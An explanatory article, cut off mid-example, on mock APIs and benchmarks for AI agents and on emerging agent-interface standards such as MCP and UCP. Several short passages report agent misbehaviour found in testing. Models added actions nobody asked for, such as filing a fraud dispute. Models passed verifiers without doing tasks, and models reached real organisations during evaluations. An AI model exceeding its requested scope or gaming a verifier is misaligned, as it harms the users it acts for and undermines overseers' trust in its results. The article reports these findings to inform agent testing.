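# Mock APIs and the Agent Economy: Standard Interfaces Through Which AI Agents Deal with Services

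## What is an interface for AI agents, and why would a service offer one?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through software and reacts to the results. Its user is the person or firm it acts for. People now have agents search for goods, book travel and handle office work. Agents still do most of this on websites designed for people, using the pages, buttons and forms that make up the graphical interface. An agent-facing interface is one that a service offers for agents to use, alongside or instead of its graphical interface. Its messages have a fixed form, so a program can read and write them without having to interpret a screen. Some of these interfaces are live and move real money, while others are mock versions, with no real goods or customers, that developers use to train and test agents.

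A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, a developer adds software that runs the model in a loop. The software gives the model the user's request and a list of available actions. The model writes an action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads on the next turn. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. A simple job may take two turns and a long one several hundred. The model receives information about the outside world only through that text (or through screenshots, if it accepts images), so how a service formats its results matters a good deal.

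An application programming interface, or API, is a fixed set of requests that one program may send to another, along with the format of each reply. APIs are decades older than agents. A phone's weather app, for example, gets its forecasts through one. A schema specifies, in machine-readable form, which fields a request or reply contains and what values they may take. A tool call is a structured request that names a function and its inputs. A model writes the request, and software executes it.

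### A keyboard for under $80

Suppose someone wants a keyboard for under $80. On a shop's website she closes the cookie notice, types "keyboard" into the search box, drags a price slider down to 80 and scrolls through the photographs. She opens a few products, notices that one has a German layout, puts another in the basket and types in her address. The page shows shipping and tax only after she has done this. She decides that the total is all right, enters a card number and presses the button to place the order.

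An agent can take the same route. The software sends the model a screenshot or the page's code, and the model writes an action, such as a click at a certain point. The software clicks, waits for the page to change and takes another screenshot. Nearly every step takes a turn of the loop, and much of what the model has to read (banners, recommendations, the footer) has nothing to do with keyboards.

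If the shop has an API, three requests are enough. The shop below is invented, but the form is ordinary. The program begins by asking for products:

```
GET /products?query=keyboard&layout=US&max_price=80
```

and the shop's server replies:

```
{
  "currency": "USD",
  "products": [
    { "id": "kb-207", "name": "Compact keyboard",   "price": 64.00, "in_stock": true },
    { "id": "kb-311", "name": "Full-size keyboard", "price": 78.50, "in_stock": true }
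  ]
}
```

Next the program sends a product's id, a quantity and an address, and gets back an order number and a total. For the compact keyboard that might be $64.00, plus $5.99 for shipping and $5.60 in tax, which makes $75.59. The last request carries the order number and a proof of payment, and the reply is a confirmation. (What should count as proof when nobody is there to type a card number is a hard problem of its own.)

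The model writes a tool call, `search_products(query="keyboard", layout="US", max_price=80)`, and the software turns it into the request above, so the model does not have to compose web addresses. The schema defines `max_price` as a number and limits `layout` to a short list of codes. If the model writes "eighty dollars" for `max_price`, the software can reject the call before an order is placed, and the model gets the error message and another turn.

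The full-size keyboard's price is under $80, but shipping and tax at the same rates bring the total to $91.36. The API labels both figures clearly, but the agent still has to work out which one its user meant, or ask her.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, define an agent interface by its "structured inputs, explicit semantics, and deterministic execution". For the keyboard shop, this means named fields with fixed types, a stated meaning for each field, and the same behaviour whenever the same request arrives in the same circumstances. Their position paper reports no experiments. Its most practical part is a list of what a service can leave implicit for people but should write down for agents, including a request's side effects and the ways it can fail. If the shop's confirmation gets lost on its way back, a person would check her email for a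 receipt. An agent that simply repeats the payment request may buy a second keyboard, unless the shop returns the first result when it receives the same order number again. Wang and colleagues ask for "safe retries" to prevent this sort of problem.

Agent interfaces also differ from most existing APIs. A programmer reads an ordinary API's documentation beforehand and writes code to suit it. An agent may first see the description in the middle of a job, and the description takes up part of a limited context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) that the agent also needs for the rest of its work. The description therefore has to be short as well as complete. The difference is one of degree, though, and agents do use APIs that were not designed for them.

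### The case for opening up

In April 2026 the designer and writer Matt Webb predicted that "headless" services, which work without a screen, would soon become much more common. According to *Headless everything for personal AI* (Willison, 2026), Webb thinks that people have a better experience asking a personal AI than using services directly, and that the AI works faster and more dependably through a headless service than by controlling a mouse pointer on a web page. The claim about speed and dependability could be tested by giving an agent the same task by both routes and comparing completion times and failures. The claim about experience depends on personal preference and probably holds better for some purchases than for others, since someone choosing a sofa, for example, may want to look at the options themselves.

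In *The Second Wave of the API-first Economy*, Brandur Leach adds a commercial reason. Leach is a software engineer who helped build the API of Heroku, a company that hosts other people's applications. He uses his own banks as an example. To move $100 from one to the other, he has to log into both and get past several security checks, and he would like to give a language model a one-sentence instruction instead. He argues that because banks sell much the same product, a customer choosing between two of them might soon choose the one with an API, and that the same could be true of any service with close competitors. He bases this forecast on his own habits and those of people around him, which is weak evidence because software engineers are unusual bank customers.

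On 15 April, Salesforce (2026), which sells software for tracking customers and sales, announced Headless 360. It lets agents reach the company's platform through APIs, typed commands, or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which a service lists its tools and an agent calls them. The launch included more than 60 new MCP tools. A month earlier, co-founder Parker Harris had asked why anyone should ever log into Salesforce again. The company argues that a firm's approval chains, business rules and permissions took years to build, and that an agent using Headless 360 works within all of them. This is a real advantage over giving an agent a bare database, but less obviously one over having it use the browser, where the same permissions already apply.

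Some of the promotion is exaggerated. Salesforce opens its announcement by claiming that everything on the platform is now open to agents, but a few paragraphs later it claims this only for "the capabilities your agents need most". In its product FAQ, Salesforce wrongly asserts that AI agents "cannot navigate user interfaces to get work done". Webb complains only that they do it slowly and unreliably. Salesforce also promises in the FAQ to keep the browser version.

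Self-protection is another reason to offer an interface for agents. In ITPro's *Salesforce wants enterprises to 'break free of a shared user interface'*, Patrick Stokes, Salesforce's president of applications and marketing, says, "The UI is not actually our product". He says the product is the platform where customers keep their data, workflows and permissions. A software company that can persuade its customers of this has less to fear when they stop opening its pages. ITPro's *Salesforce targets a sweet escape from the old school UI* (2026) also suggests that ease of use may not be the whole motive, and questions how many companies would be comfortable giving agents direct access to critical data.

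Google requires agents to use separate interfaces so that it can control what they do. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that Google announced in November 2026 that, from 1 February 2027, agents must reach Workspace, Google's set of office programs including Gmail and Drive, through its own MCP servers or command-line tool. Conventional applications may keep using the older APIs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* quotes Google's explanation that it built those APIs "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". An OAuth token is a digital pass that a user grants to a program. A person who presses "send" in a mail application means to send the message, but an agent with the same token may send one that its user never thought of. Through a separate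 interface for agents, Google can require the user's confirmation before an agent sends mail or changes a file's sharing settings.

A service can also offer agents less than it offers people. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, found from the Gmail server's list of tools that an agent could search, read, label and draft emails, but not send, reply to or forward them. Google has tools for sending but reserves them for partners.

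### How the last round of open APIs ended

Web companies have opened their services to outside programs once before. Leach recalls in his essay that in 2011 his team at Heroku set out to run its dashboard entirely on its public API, and a developer none of them had met used the API to build Heroku's first iPhone app. Facebook had released its Open Graph API the year before. Twitter let a program do almost anything with just a username and password, and a site called ProgrammableWeb catalogued new APIs. This openness came partly from the idealism of engineers who had grown up with the early internet. The companies also expected to gain, because outsiders would build add-ons that kept users around.

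Then the companies restricted access to their APIs. Twitter, short of revenue, closed access to its full stream of posts. It also restricted and finally locked out the independent apps through which many people read it. Facebook imposed strict reviews after the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which one app gathered data on millions of its users. Instagram withdrew its public API, in Leach's view because it saw no reason to share advertising revenue. Even GitHub, which stayed fairly open, began to require logins and limit the number of requests. APIs continued to do well at companies such as Stripe and Twilio, whose customers were developers who paid for the service. This account is Leach's recollection as a participant, and the motives are his interpretation, but the closures are not in dispute.

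Leach expects a second wave of APIs to last longer because they will be used differently. Outside companies used the old APIs to build products on top of a platform, whereas an agent uses an API to do for one user what that user could already do in the app. The agent needs no more access than the user has, and the platform can limit it to roughly one person's pace. Leach cites the workplace chat service Slack, whose limits of around 50 channel reads a minute are more than enough for a single account but far too low for copying the whole service.

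The distinction is weaker than he makes it. The apps that Twitter locked out also gave individual users another way into their own accounts. They replaced Twitter's own screen, so Twitter lost the power to decide what those users saw. An agent replaces the service's screen too, and the company behind the agent may be larger than the service.

Advertising therefore remains as good a reason for a service to stay closed as it was for Instagram. An agent that fetches posts as text doesn't look at advertisements, and Leach himself expects little openness from Instagram or TikTok. A shop that sells the top places in its search results has the same problem to a lesser degree. Leach also expects little openness from monopolies such as Xfinity, the American cable company, because their customers have nowhere else to go.

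Privacy also remains a problem, because an agent that reads a user's mailbox reads messages from other people who never agreed to it. Help Net Security reports that Google's new terms forbid developers to store raw Workspace data permanently or to train models on it. But it will be much harder for Google to check what developers do with the data once they have it than to refuse a request.

Abuse and the cost of heavy traffic look easier to manage. Gerke reports in *Google zieht die Zügel an* that Google's free tier allows 5,000 MCP requests a day for each project and each Workspace service. By Google's count, more than 99% of active developers stay within the free quotas. Heavier users will pay from April 2027.

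For business software vendors, pricing is the sharper worry. They have long charged by the seat, that is, for each person with a login. Willison remarked that headless services would "play havoc" with this. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) advises firms that sell agents that a price per user makes sense only where value rises with the number of users, and that an agent that processes transactions on its own may deliver value with no users at all. Established vendors have the same problem when their customers use agents. If one agent does the work of forty clerks in a vendor's software, the customer may not renew thirty-nine of the seats.

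Salesforce has responded by moving to charge for the use of outside agents. The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported that it planned to make companies register these agents as a step toward charging. By December, according to LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026), its price list distinguished two kinds of agent, and the more autonomous kind would consume paid credits whenever it used the Salesforce MCP server. So two large vendors have chosen to charge for access and ration it, whereas the platforms of the 2010s closed it off. Both already sell to paying customers, and APIs survived in that kind of business last time, so their choice is weak evidence about what a free, advertising-funded service will do.

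"Agent economy" here means an economy in which agents find, pay for and supply services with little human action in each transaction. A person may still set the budget, as the buyer of the keyboard did, and a firm may still decide what its agents can sell and at what price.

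## What is a mock API, and what do agents learn from one?

A mock API answers requests as a real service would, but doesn't carry them out. Programmers used mock APIs long before there were AI agents. Someone writing an online shop's payment page may have to run her code hundreds of times before it works, and she doesn't want to charge a card every time. So she points the code at a small program that accepts the same payment request and replies that the payment went through. She can also make it reply that the bank declined the card, which a real bank won't do on demand.

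Canned replies are enough for her because she wrote the code and knows which requests it will send, but nobody knows what an agent will request. It may search three times, put the wrong keyboard in the basket, take it out again and look up an old order. If the mock reported one keyboard in the basket whatever the agent had done, the test would be worthless. A mock API for agents therefore has to keep track of what has happened so far, which makes it a small working model of the service.

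### Building a pretend shop

Take the keyboard shop again. The builder starts with a database of invented products, customers and orders. She then writes the functions that the agent may call. `search_products` only reads the database, while `add_to_cart`, `pay` and `refund` change it. The last of these might look like this:

```
def refund(order_id, payment_method):
    order = orders.get(order_id)
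    if order is None:
        return "Error: order not found"
    if order["status"] != "delivered":
        return "Error: order not yet delivered"
    order["status"] = "refunded"
    order["refunded_to"] = payment_method
    return "Refund recorded"
```

No money moves. The function changes two fields in a record and returns a sentence for the model to read.

The agent also gets a written policy as ordinary text. Suppose it allows refunds only within 30 days, to the card used for the purchase, and after the customer has confirmed. The function above doesn't enforce any of these rules. The builder could add the checks, but leaving a few out lets her test whether the agent follows the policy. Real companies also rely on their clerks to apply some rules that their software doesn't enforce.

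The customer is a second language model with private instructions. It might play a woman who bought the full-size keyboard three weeks ago, wants the refund on a gift card, and will accept it on her original card if the shop insists. The agent learns this only by talking to her.

The last part is the verifier, a program that checks whether the task was done after the agent finishes. The builder works out beforehand what the database should contain at the end. In this case, the order should be refunded to the original card and everything else should be unchanged. The verifier compares this expected result with the actual database. An agent fails if it refunds the order to the gift card, or if it promises a refund but never calls the function. The builder then resets the database so that the next attempt starts from the same point.

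### τ-bench, AppWorld and their successors

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for this design. It is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring) from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, and it covers a shop and an airline. In one shop task, the simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and also to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only the return or the exchange, so she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. To succeed, the agent must make exactly one change to the database, the return of the bottle, and mention both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64, in its messages.

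Writing a task like this takes work because it must have exactly one correct outcome. If the instructions don't mention a preferred card, the simulated customer may pick a different one each time, and an agent can fail without making a mistake. Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times with an older model and checked the tasks with low success rates for such gaps. They also acknowledge that the verifier can miss policy violations. An agent that returns the bottle without asking for confirmation still passes, because the final database is the same.

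When they withheld the policy in one experiment, GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop, but from 33.2% to 10.8% at the airline. Common sense was nearly enough for the shop's rules, but an agent can't guess airline rules such as baggage allowances that depend on membership level and cabin.

AppWorld, also from 2024, is broader, and its agent has no customer to talk to. It imitates nine everyday applications, including Amazon, Gmail and the payment service Venmo, and the agent writes short programs that call their functions. According to *ProST* (2025), which uses AppWorld in its experiments, the simulation has 457 functions and 370,000 rows of data on around 100 invented people. These people have families and flatmates, so a task can depend on who lives with whom. A typical task takes nearly ten calls, and according to *Position* (2026) the output of one call is often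 the input to the next. Some test tasks use applications that the agent did not see in training.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave the customer tools as well. In its telephone company tasks, the customer has a mock phone with settings such as airplane mode. The agent can't operate the phone, so it has to talk her through the repair. Success rates were around 20 points lower than when the agent operated everything itself. The phone also made the simulated customer more reliable, since what she reports now depends on its state. She made errors in 16% of conversations in the telephone tasks, compared with 40% in the original shop tasks, and critical errors in 6%, compared with 12%. Some of the failures on the older tasks may therefore have been caused by the simulated customer.

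| Mock service | Data behind it | Functions for the agent | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench shop (2024) | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 15 | 115 |
| τ-bench airline (2024) | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations | 13 | 50 |
| AppWorld (2024) | about 100 users, 101 database tables | 457 | 750 |
| τ²-bench telephone company (2025) | 5 plans, 9 lines, 4 customers | 13, and 30 more for the customer | 114 |

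Later designs mostly vary these elements. *T1-Bench* (2026) has a simulated customer who may change or cancel a booking halfway through. *I-PTC* (2026) introduces PTC-Bench, which has ten mock services, including Uber, DoorDash and Venmo. Some calls to them fail temporarily, as calls to real services do.

### Passing eight times in a row

A shop that handles a million refunds needs an agent that gets the same request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all of k separate tries at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task has about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. That suits work where someone can check the attempts and keep the best one. It doesn't suit customer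 service, where each customer gets only one attempt and a correct refund doesn't undo earlier wrong ones.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent passes three runs out of four, three of the six possible pairs of runs contain no failure, so pass^2 is 50%. Squaring 75% would give 56%, and on average that method overstates reliability when there are few runs.

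GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but under 25% eight times in a row. The second figure would have been about 2% if every task had been equally hard for it, and 61% if it had always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest. So the model could do some tasks nearly every time but was inconsistent on many others. A company could use results like these to decide which requests to hand over to an agent, provided it tests each kind of request many times.

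### Scores since then

Scores on the early tasks have risen a lot. GPT-4o scored 35.2% on the airline tasks in 2024. Two models from early 2025 share first place on Princeton HAL's public leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, with 56%. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) puts the best models above 80% on the shop, airline and telephone tasks. Better models explain only part of the rise, because the tasks changed too. *MAD-OPD* (2026) mentions more than 75 fixes to the shop and airline tasks, and Sierra's *τ³-Bench* credits many of the fixes to an audit by Amazon. Some of the original answer keys were wrong, so an agent could fail a task it had done correctly.

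In March 2026, Sierra added a harder service, a mock bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The agent has to find the documents that apply, and some of the functions it needs appear only in them. At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of tasks on one try and 9.3% four times in a row. Giving the agent the right documents raised the one-try figure only to about 40%, so searching was only part of the difficulty. Sierra also found that many models took the right actions and then added others nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only wanted a new card.

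GPT-5.5 later scored 37.4%, and 20.6% when it had to succeed on all four tries. The highest scores on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a table kept by a company that tests AI models, are 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max and 50.7% for Grok 4.6. These scores aren't strictly comparable with Sierra's own results because Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a newer version of the test in August.

AutomationBench is closer to office work. It comes from Zapier, a company that connects business applications, and the edition that Artificial Analysis (2026) runs has 657 tasks across 40 simulated applications. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, an agent gets only two tools, one to search descriptions of the applications' functions and one to send requests, so it has to find the right function during the task. The verifier doesn't count anything that was already true at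 the start, because otherwise, as *Occamy-1.0* (2026) points out, a model could score by doing nothing.

GPT-6 Astra leads with 68.5%, which includes credit for partly finished tasks. Artificial Analysis found that it finished only 41.6% of tasks completely and without breaking a rule. The lower figure is the relevant one for most business purposes, because someone has to find and finish the work that an agent left half done.

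### Copies of whole websites

A replica website copies a service's pages as well, so the agent has to find the search box and press the button. The same database and verifier can sit behind a replica or a mock API. A replica prepares agents for the web as it is now, and a mock API prepares them for services with an interface of their own. (The WebMall test shops let researchers compare the two routes directly.)

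*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues) provides replicas of 11 well-known sites, such as Omnizon for Amazon and GoMail for Gmail, and 112 tasks to complete on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, at 41%. Every price, stock level and date on these sites is fixed, the agent is already logged in, and there are no CAPTCHAs. Testers can switch on certain problems, such as slow pages or a taxi app that finds no driver.

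The large AI companies build copies of this kind for training as well as testing. TechRepublic's *Tech Giants Build Fake Amazon and Gmail to Train AI Agents* (2025), relaying a New York Times story, named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as doing so. Training demands more of a site than testing does. In one common method, a strong model attempts thousands of tasks, the verifier discards the failures, and a weaker model learns to imitate the successful attempts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task many times, and after each round its developers adjust it to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Both methods need the site to be the same on the thousandth attempt as on the first, and no real shop would allow that much traffic.

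Replicating a website used to take a lot of programming. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent rebuild 149 sites from screenshots, at an average of 83.5 minutes and $3.60 each. The coding agent also wrote an API for each copy. The agent in training still clicks through the pages, but the verifier uses the API to look up the correct answer in the database, such as the cheapest flat in Columbus, Ohio.

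The savings come with lower accuracy. When graduate students checked a small sample of tasks, 90% could be carried out, but the verifier judged only 76% correctly. Most of the errors occurred because databases filled with different data after a reset, which the builders can detect by rerunning the check. Program checks are still the better choice. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, tested agents on 33 desktop applications and found that such checks agreed with human judges more closely than a language model's verdict did, especially when a screenshot doesn't show the relevant detail.

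### What training on copies achieves

Chae and colleagues trained two small models on their copies and tested them on sites the models had not seen. One model's success rate rose by 6.06 percentage points, from 7.88% to 13.94%, and the other's rose by 9.09 points. The first model's relative gain is large, but it is still a poor agent.

Microsoft's *Echoverse*, from July 2026, reports larger gains from fewer, more elaborate copies. Ten of its twelve "worlds" stand in for products such as email, banking and health records, and the other two each train one skill, either picking dates or setting filters. GPT-5.4 solved the tasks, and a much smaller model learned from the solutions that passed the database check. The smaller model's average score in these worlds rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4.

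The same training helped much less on the live web. The small model went from 66.5% to 71.5% on one set of tasks and from 40.5% to 43.4% on another. Microsoft attributes this to coverage, because the worlds mostly imitate services behind a login and the live tests use public sites. This explanation has some support, since adding a copy of a code-hosting site to the training raised the score on the real GitHub from 58.5% to 63.4%. But a model will do better in the worlds it practised in anyway, so the live results are the better guide to what it learned.

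Microsoft also compared training on shallow copies, which have short, self-contained tasks, to training on deep copies, where an early step changes what is possible later. Training on the shallow copy of a recipe site lowered the score on the real site from 80% to 75%, while the deep copy raised it to 85%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the shallow copy made no difference and the deep one raised the score from 48% to 65%. The Hugging Face test has only 37 tasks, so the gain is about six tasks. The result is plausible, but it needs repeating on more sites.

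The agents in all these experiments worked through pages, so we can infer little from the gains about training on mock APIs. Wei and colleagues mention projects that build simulated APIs for training, such as AgentScaler. A mock API takes less work to build because there are no pages to copy, but an agent can't learn to use a date picker from one.

### Who buys them

Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, questioned 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that supply them with environments. Older firms that used to sell hand-labelled data are also suppliers, and the AI companies build many environments themselves. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. A simple website replica costs about $20,000, a faithful copy of a product like Slack perhaps $300,000, and a single task usually between $200 and $2,000. Exclusive use costs four to five times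 as much. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments within a year.

Office work is one of the fastest-growing areas. Quality is the main complaint. One researcher told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that people let an AI write the copy and hardly check it. Buyers worry most about models that pass the verifier without doing the task, because training then rewards the trick. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, there are no successes and failures for reinforcement learning to compare, so buyers want tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time.

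Most of this information comes from people who sell or buy the product. Several of them agreed on the price of a task, and two founders independently gave the same premium for exclusive use, but only one person gave a figure for a copy of Slack. Their answers still show that mock services have become a business of some size, while many real services have no interface for agents.

### Do mock services foreshadow real ones?

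Whoever builds a mock shop has to decide which functions an agent needs, what each should accept and what it should return when something goes wrong. The shop in τ-bench has seven functions that change data: they cover cancelling an order, returning or exchanging delivered goods, and changing an address, a payment method or the items in an order. A real shop that opened its after-sales service to agents would probably need much the same list. It could also learn from agents' failures in the mock. In τ-bench, for example, the exchange function works only once per order, so an agent that exchanges one item straight away can't exchange a second. A shop that sees agents make this mistake in a mock can change the function before the problem affects real customers.

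But mock APIs also borrow much from real ones. Zapier's simulated applications copy the required fields and error messages of existing APIs, and Yao and colleagues describe their shop as a simplification of real ones. Developers can build a mock without permission from the company it imitates. AppWorld has a pretend Amazon that lets any agent shop through an API, while the real Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site, as Barber and Denain note.

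The mocks leave out most of what makes commerce difficult. Fraud is nearly absent. The customer in τ-bench may be vague or stubborn, but she isn't using a stolen account to get a refund, and REAL's agents never have to prove who they are. Stock doesn't change either. In a real shop, someone else may buy the last keyboard between the agent's search and payment, and the agent then has to decide whether a similar one for $4 more is acceptable. Builders could add changing stock quite easily, and the scripted failures in REAL and PTC-Bench are a start, but if stock depends on other buyers, it is harder to keep every attempt identical.

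Hostile sellers are harder to imitate. The builder of a mock shop writes the product descriptions and gains nothing by misleading the agent, whereas a real seller earns money if the agent picks their product and will keep changing the wording until it does. Simulated markets with many agents partly reproduce this behavior. Mistakes in a mock also have no legal consequences. A wrong refund disappears at the next reset, but in a real shop somebody loses money and may want it back. A high score on a mock service therefore means that an agent can operate the functions and follow the rules when everybody else acts in good faith. An agent needs that ability before it can work in a real shop, but it may not be enough.

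### Where pretence ends

A good mock API accepts the same requests as the real service and sends the same kind of replies. This makes it useful for practice, but it also means that an agent may be unable to tell which one it is using. The only difference may be an address and a key in a settings file. If someone enters the real service's by mistake, the agent will carry on as before but place real orders.

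In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during evaluations. It attributed this to misconfigured tests.

How far such a mistake can spread depends on how the builder set up the test environment. τ-bench's functions only change records in a local database, so the most damage an agent can do through them is to corrupt those records. An agent with a working computer and a network connection can reach any service the connection allows, and only the settings around it keep the test contained. Telling the model that it is in a test doesn't limit what it can reach, and may make it less careful if the statement is false. Builders can protect outsiders more reliably by cutting the outbound connection and giving the agent only test accounts and card numbers that no real service accepts.

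## What could a standard interface for agents look like?

Suppose ten assistants buy from 1,000 shops, each with its own API. Developers have to write a connection for each pair, or 10,000 in total. If everyone follows one standard, developers write one piece of software for each assistant and each shop, or 1,010 in total. Adding an eleventh assistant takes 1,000 more connections without the standard and one more piece of software with it.

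The real saving is smaller because many shops run on the same software, so one connection to a host such as Shopify can reach all the shops on it. Standards also tend not to cover everything. Amazon says shops that build a checkout for its Alexa+ assistant can reuse most of it with other assistants, but not the part that declares how to pay. If all ten assistants had their own payment method, the shops would still have to maintain up to 10,000 small payment components between them.

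A language model can read the description of an API it has never seen and work out how to call it, so nobody has to write that connection by hand. But it has to interpret each shop's API from scratch, and it can misread any of them.

The existing standards differ in how much they leave for the model to interpret. MCP fixes how a service lists its functions and how an agent calls them, but the service decides what the functions are. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google launched in January 2026, also fixes the functions, though mainly for shopping. According to *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026), a shop can offer UCP through MCP, an ordinary API or Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to hand work to each other.

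### Finding the service

An agent that knows a shop's web address can look for a file in an agreed place, which under UCP is `/.well-known/ucp`. This manifest lists the protocol version, the addresses for requests, the shop's payment methods and its capabilities, such as checkout or delivery. Agent2Agent similarly uses an "agent card", usually at `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, which lists an agent's name, skills, address and the ways to log in. With MCP, a user or developer usually enters the server's address or picks it from a directory.

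An agent can't learn from any of these files which shop sells a good keyboard. For that, it still needs a search engine, a product feed or a list of shops it knows.

NLWeb, which Microsoft introduced in 2025, helps once the agent has reached a site. The agent sends a question in plain language, such as "quiet keyboards with a US layout under $80", to an address ending in `/ask`. The site replies with matching items described in Schema.org, a shared vocabulary of types and fields (such as product, price and brand) that many sites already include in their pages for search engines. The agent doesn't have to learn the shop's search filters, but it relies on the site to interpret the question correctly. If the site's software overlooks "quiet", the agent gets a list of keyboards with no sign that this requirement was ignored.

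A manifest also needs protection against false claims, since anyone can publish one. UCP starts each capability's name with a web domain written backwards, so `dev.ucp.shopping.checkout` belongs to ucp.dev. An agent may fetch the capability's schema only from a matching domain and must ignore the capability if the domain doesn't match. This check shows who published a definition, but not whether the publisher is honest.

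### Learning what it can do

With MCP, the agent's software sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tools. The keyboard shop's reply might include this one:

```
{ "name": "search_products",
  "description": "Search products in stock. Prices exclude shipping and tax.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query":     { "type": "string" },
      "layout":    { "type": "string", "enum": ["US", "UK", "DE"] },
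      "max_price": { "type": "number", "description": "In US dollars" } },
    "required": ["query"] } }
```

To use the tool, the agent's software sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and inputs, and the result comes back as text, structured data or both. The agent can tell from the brief remark about shipping and tax that a $78.50 keyboard may end up costing more than $80.

Another shop may call its tool `find_items` and require the price in cents. In a real example from *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025), GitHub's MCP server required the repository's owner and name to fetch a file, while GitLab's required a project number. A model can usually handle such differences, but a developer can't write one test, or one safety rule, that covers both.

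UCP fixes the names, so the two sides only have to establish which capabilities they share. The assistant also publishes a profile, and sends the profile's address with every request. The shop keeps the capabilities that appear in both profiles, picks the latest version that both support, and drops any extension whose parent capability is missing. If the shop offers checkout, delivery and discounts, and the assistant supports checkout, delivery and order tracking, they use checkout and delivery. The buyer may then be unable to enter a discount code that would have worked on the website. If they share no capabilities, the shop can send a link to its ordinary pages.

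The standard's versions are named by date, and the current one, 2026-08-25, is the fourth. Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* reports that it lets agents order groceries by weight and split a payment between several methods. It also contains changes that break older software, which brings back some of the work the standard saved. Shops can run older versions alongside the new one, so the 1,010 parties don't all have to update on the same day. Shopify added the new version to its storefronts without requiring changes to existing integrations.

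### Tools that come with the page

WebMCP is a proposed browser standard that puts the tools in the web page. The page's code registers each tool with a name, description, schema and function. The browser shows the descriptions to the agent and runs the function when the agent calls it. A shop can reuse the code behind its buttons. Because this happens in an open page, the user is already logged in, can watch the basket fill, and can take over. But the agent has to load the page first and loses the tools when it leaves.

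VOIX, proposed in *Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025), does much the same by adding two tags to HTML. A `<tool>` tag declares an action and its inputs, and a `<context>` tag holds facts that the agent may need, such as what is in the shopping basket. When the agent calls a tool, the browser sends a "call" event to the page, and the page's code carries out the action. If the developer has marked the tool as returning a result, the agent waits for a "return" event before it answers the user.

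This arrangement also keeps the user's conversation with the agent hidden from the website. The agent sees only what the page declares, so it doesn't see a half-written private message elsewhere on the page. That protection depends on the browser software, though, because an extension that can find the tags can generally read the rest of the page too.

Schultze and colleagues tested VOIX with 16 people, who built six working applications in three days. The participants gave it a usability score of 72 out of 100, compared with an industry average of 68. They had little trouble with the tags but found it hard to decide which tools were worth having. They were building new applications, after a workshop and with help available. Adding tools to an old website is harder, and Schultze and colleagues expect that some tools will no longer match the site as it changes.

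### Buying the keyboard

Here is the purchase of the compact keyboard under UCP's current version. The shop is still invented, and the example leaves out signatures and most of the fields. The assistant begins with the manifest:

```
GET https://shop.example/.well-known/ucp

{ "ucp": {
    "version": "2026-08-25",
    "services": { "dev.ucp.shopping": [
      { "transport": "rest", "endpoint": "https://shop.example/ucp/v1" } ] },
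    "payment_handlers": { "com.example.pay": [ ... ] },
    "capabilities": {
      "dev.ucp.shopping.fulfillment": [ { "version": "2026-08-25" } ],
      "dev.ucp.shopping.checkout":    [ { "version": "2026-08-25" } ] } } }
```

It then opens a checkout session, which is the shop's record of one purchase in progress. Amounts are in cents:

```
POST https://shop.example/ucp/v1/checkout-sessions
UCP-Agent: profile="https://assistant.example/profile.json"

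{ "line_items": [ { "item": { "id": "kb-207" }, "quantity": 1 } ] }
```

```
{ "id": "chk_81", "status": "incomplete", "currency": "USD",
  "totals": [ { "type": "subtotal", "amount": 6400 },
              { "type": "total",    "amount": 6400 } ],
  "messages": [ { "type": "error", "code": "field_required",
                  "path": "$.buyer.email", "severity": "recoverable",
                  "content": "Buyer email is required" } ],
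  "continue_url": "https://shop.example/checkout-sessions/chk_81" }
```

The assistant supplies the email address, along with the delivery details:

```
PUT https://shop.example/ucp/v1/checkout-sessions/chk_81

{ "line_items": [ { "item": { "id": "kb-207" }, "quantity": 1 } ],
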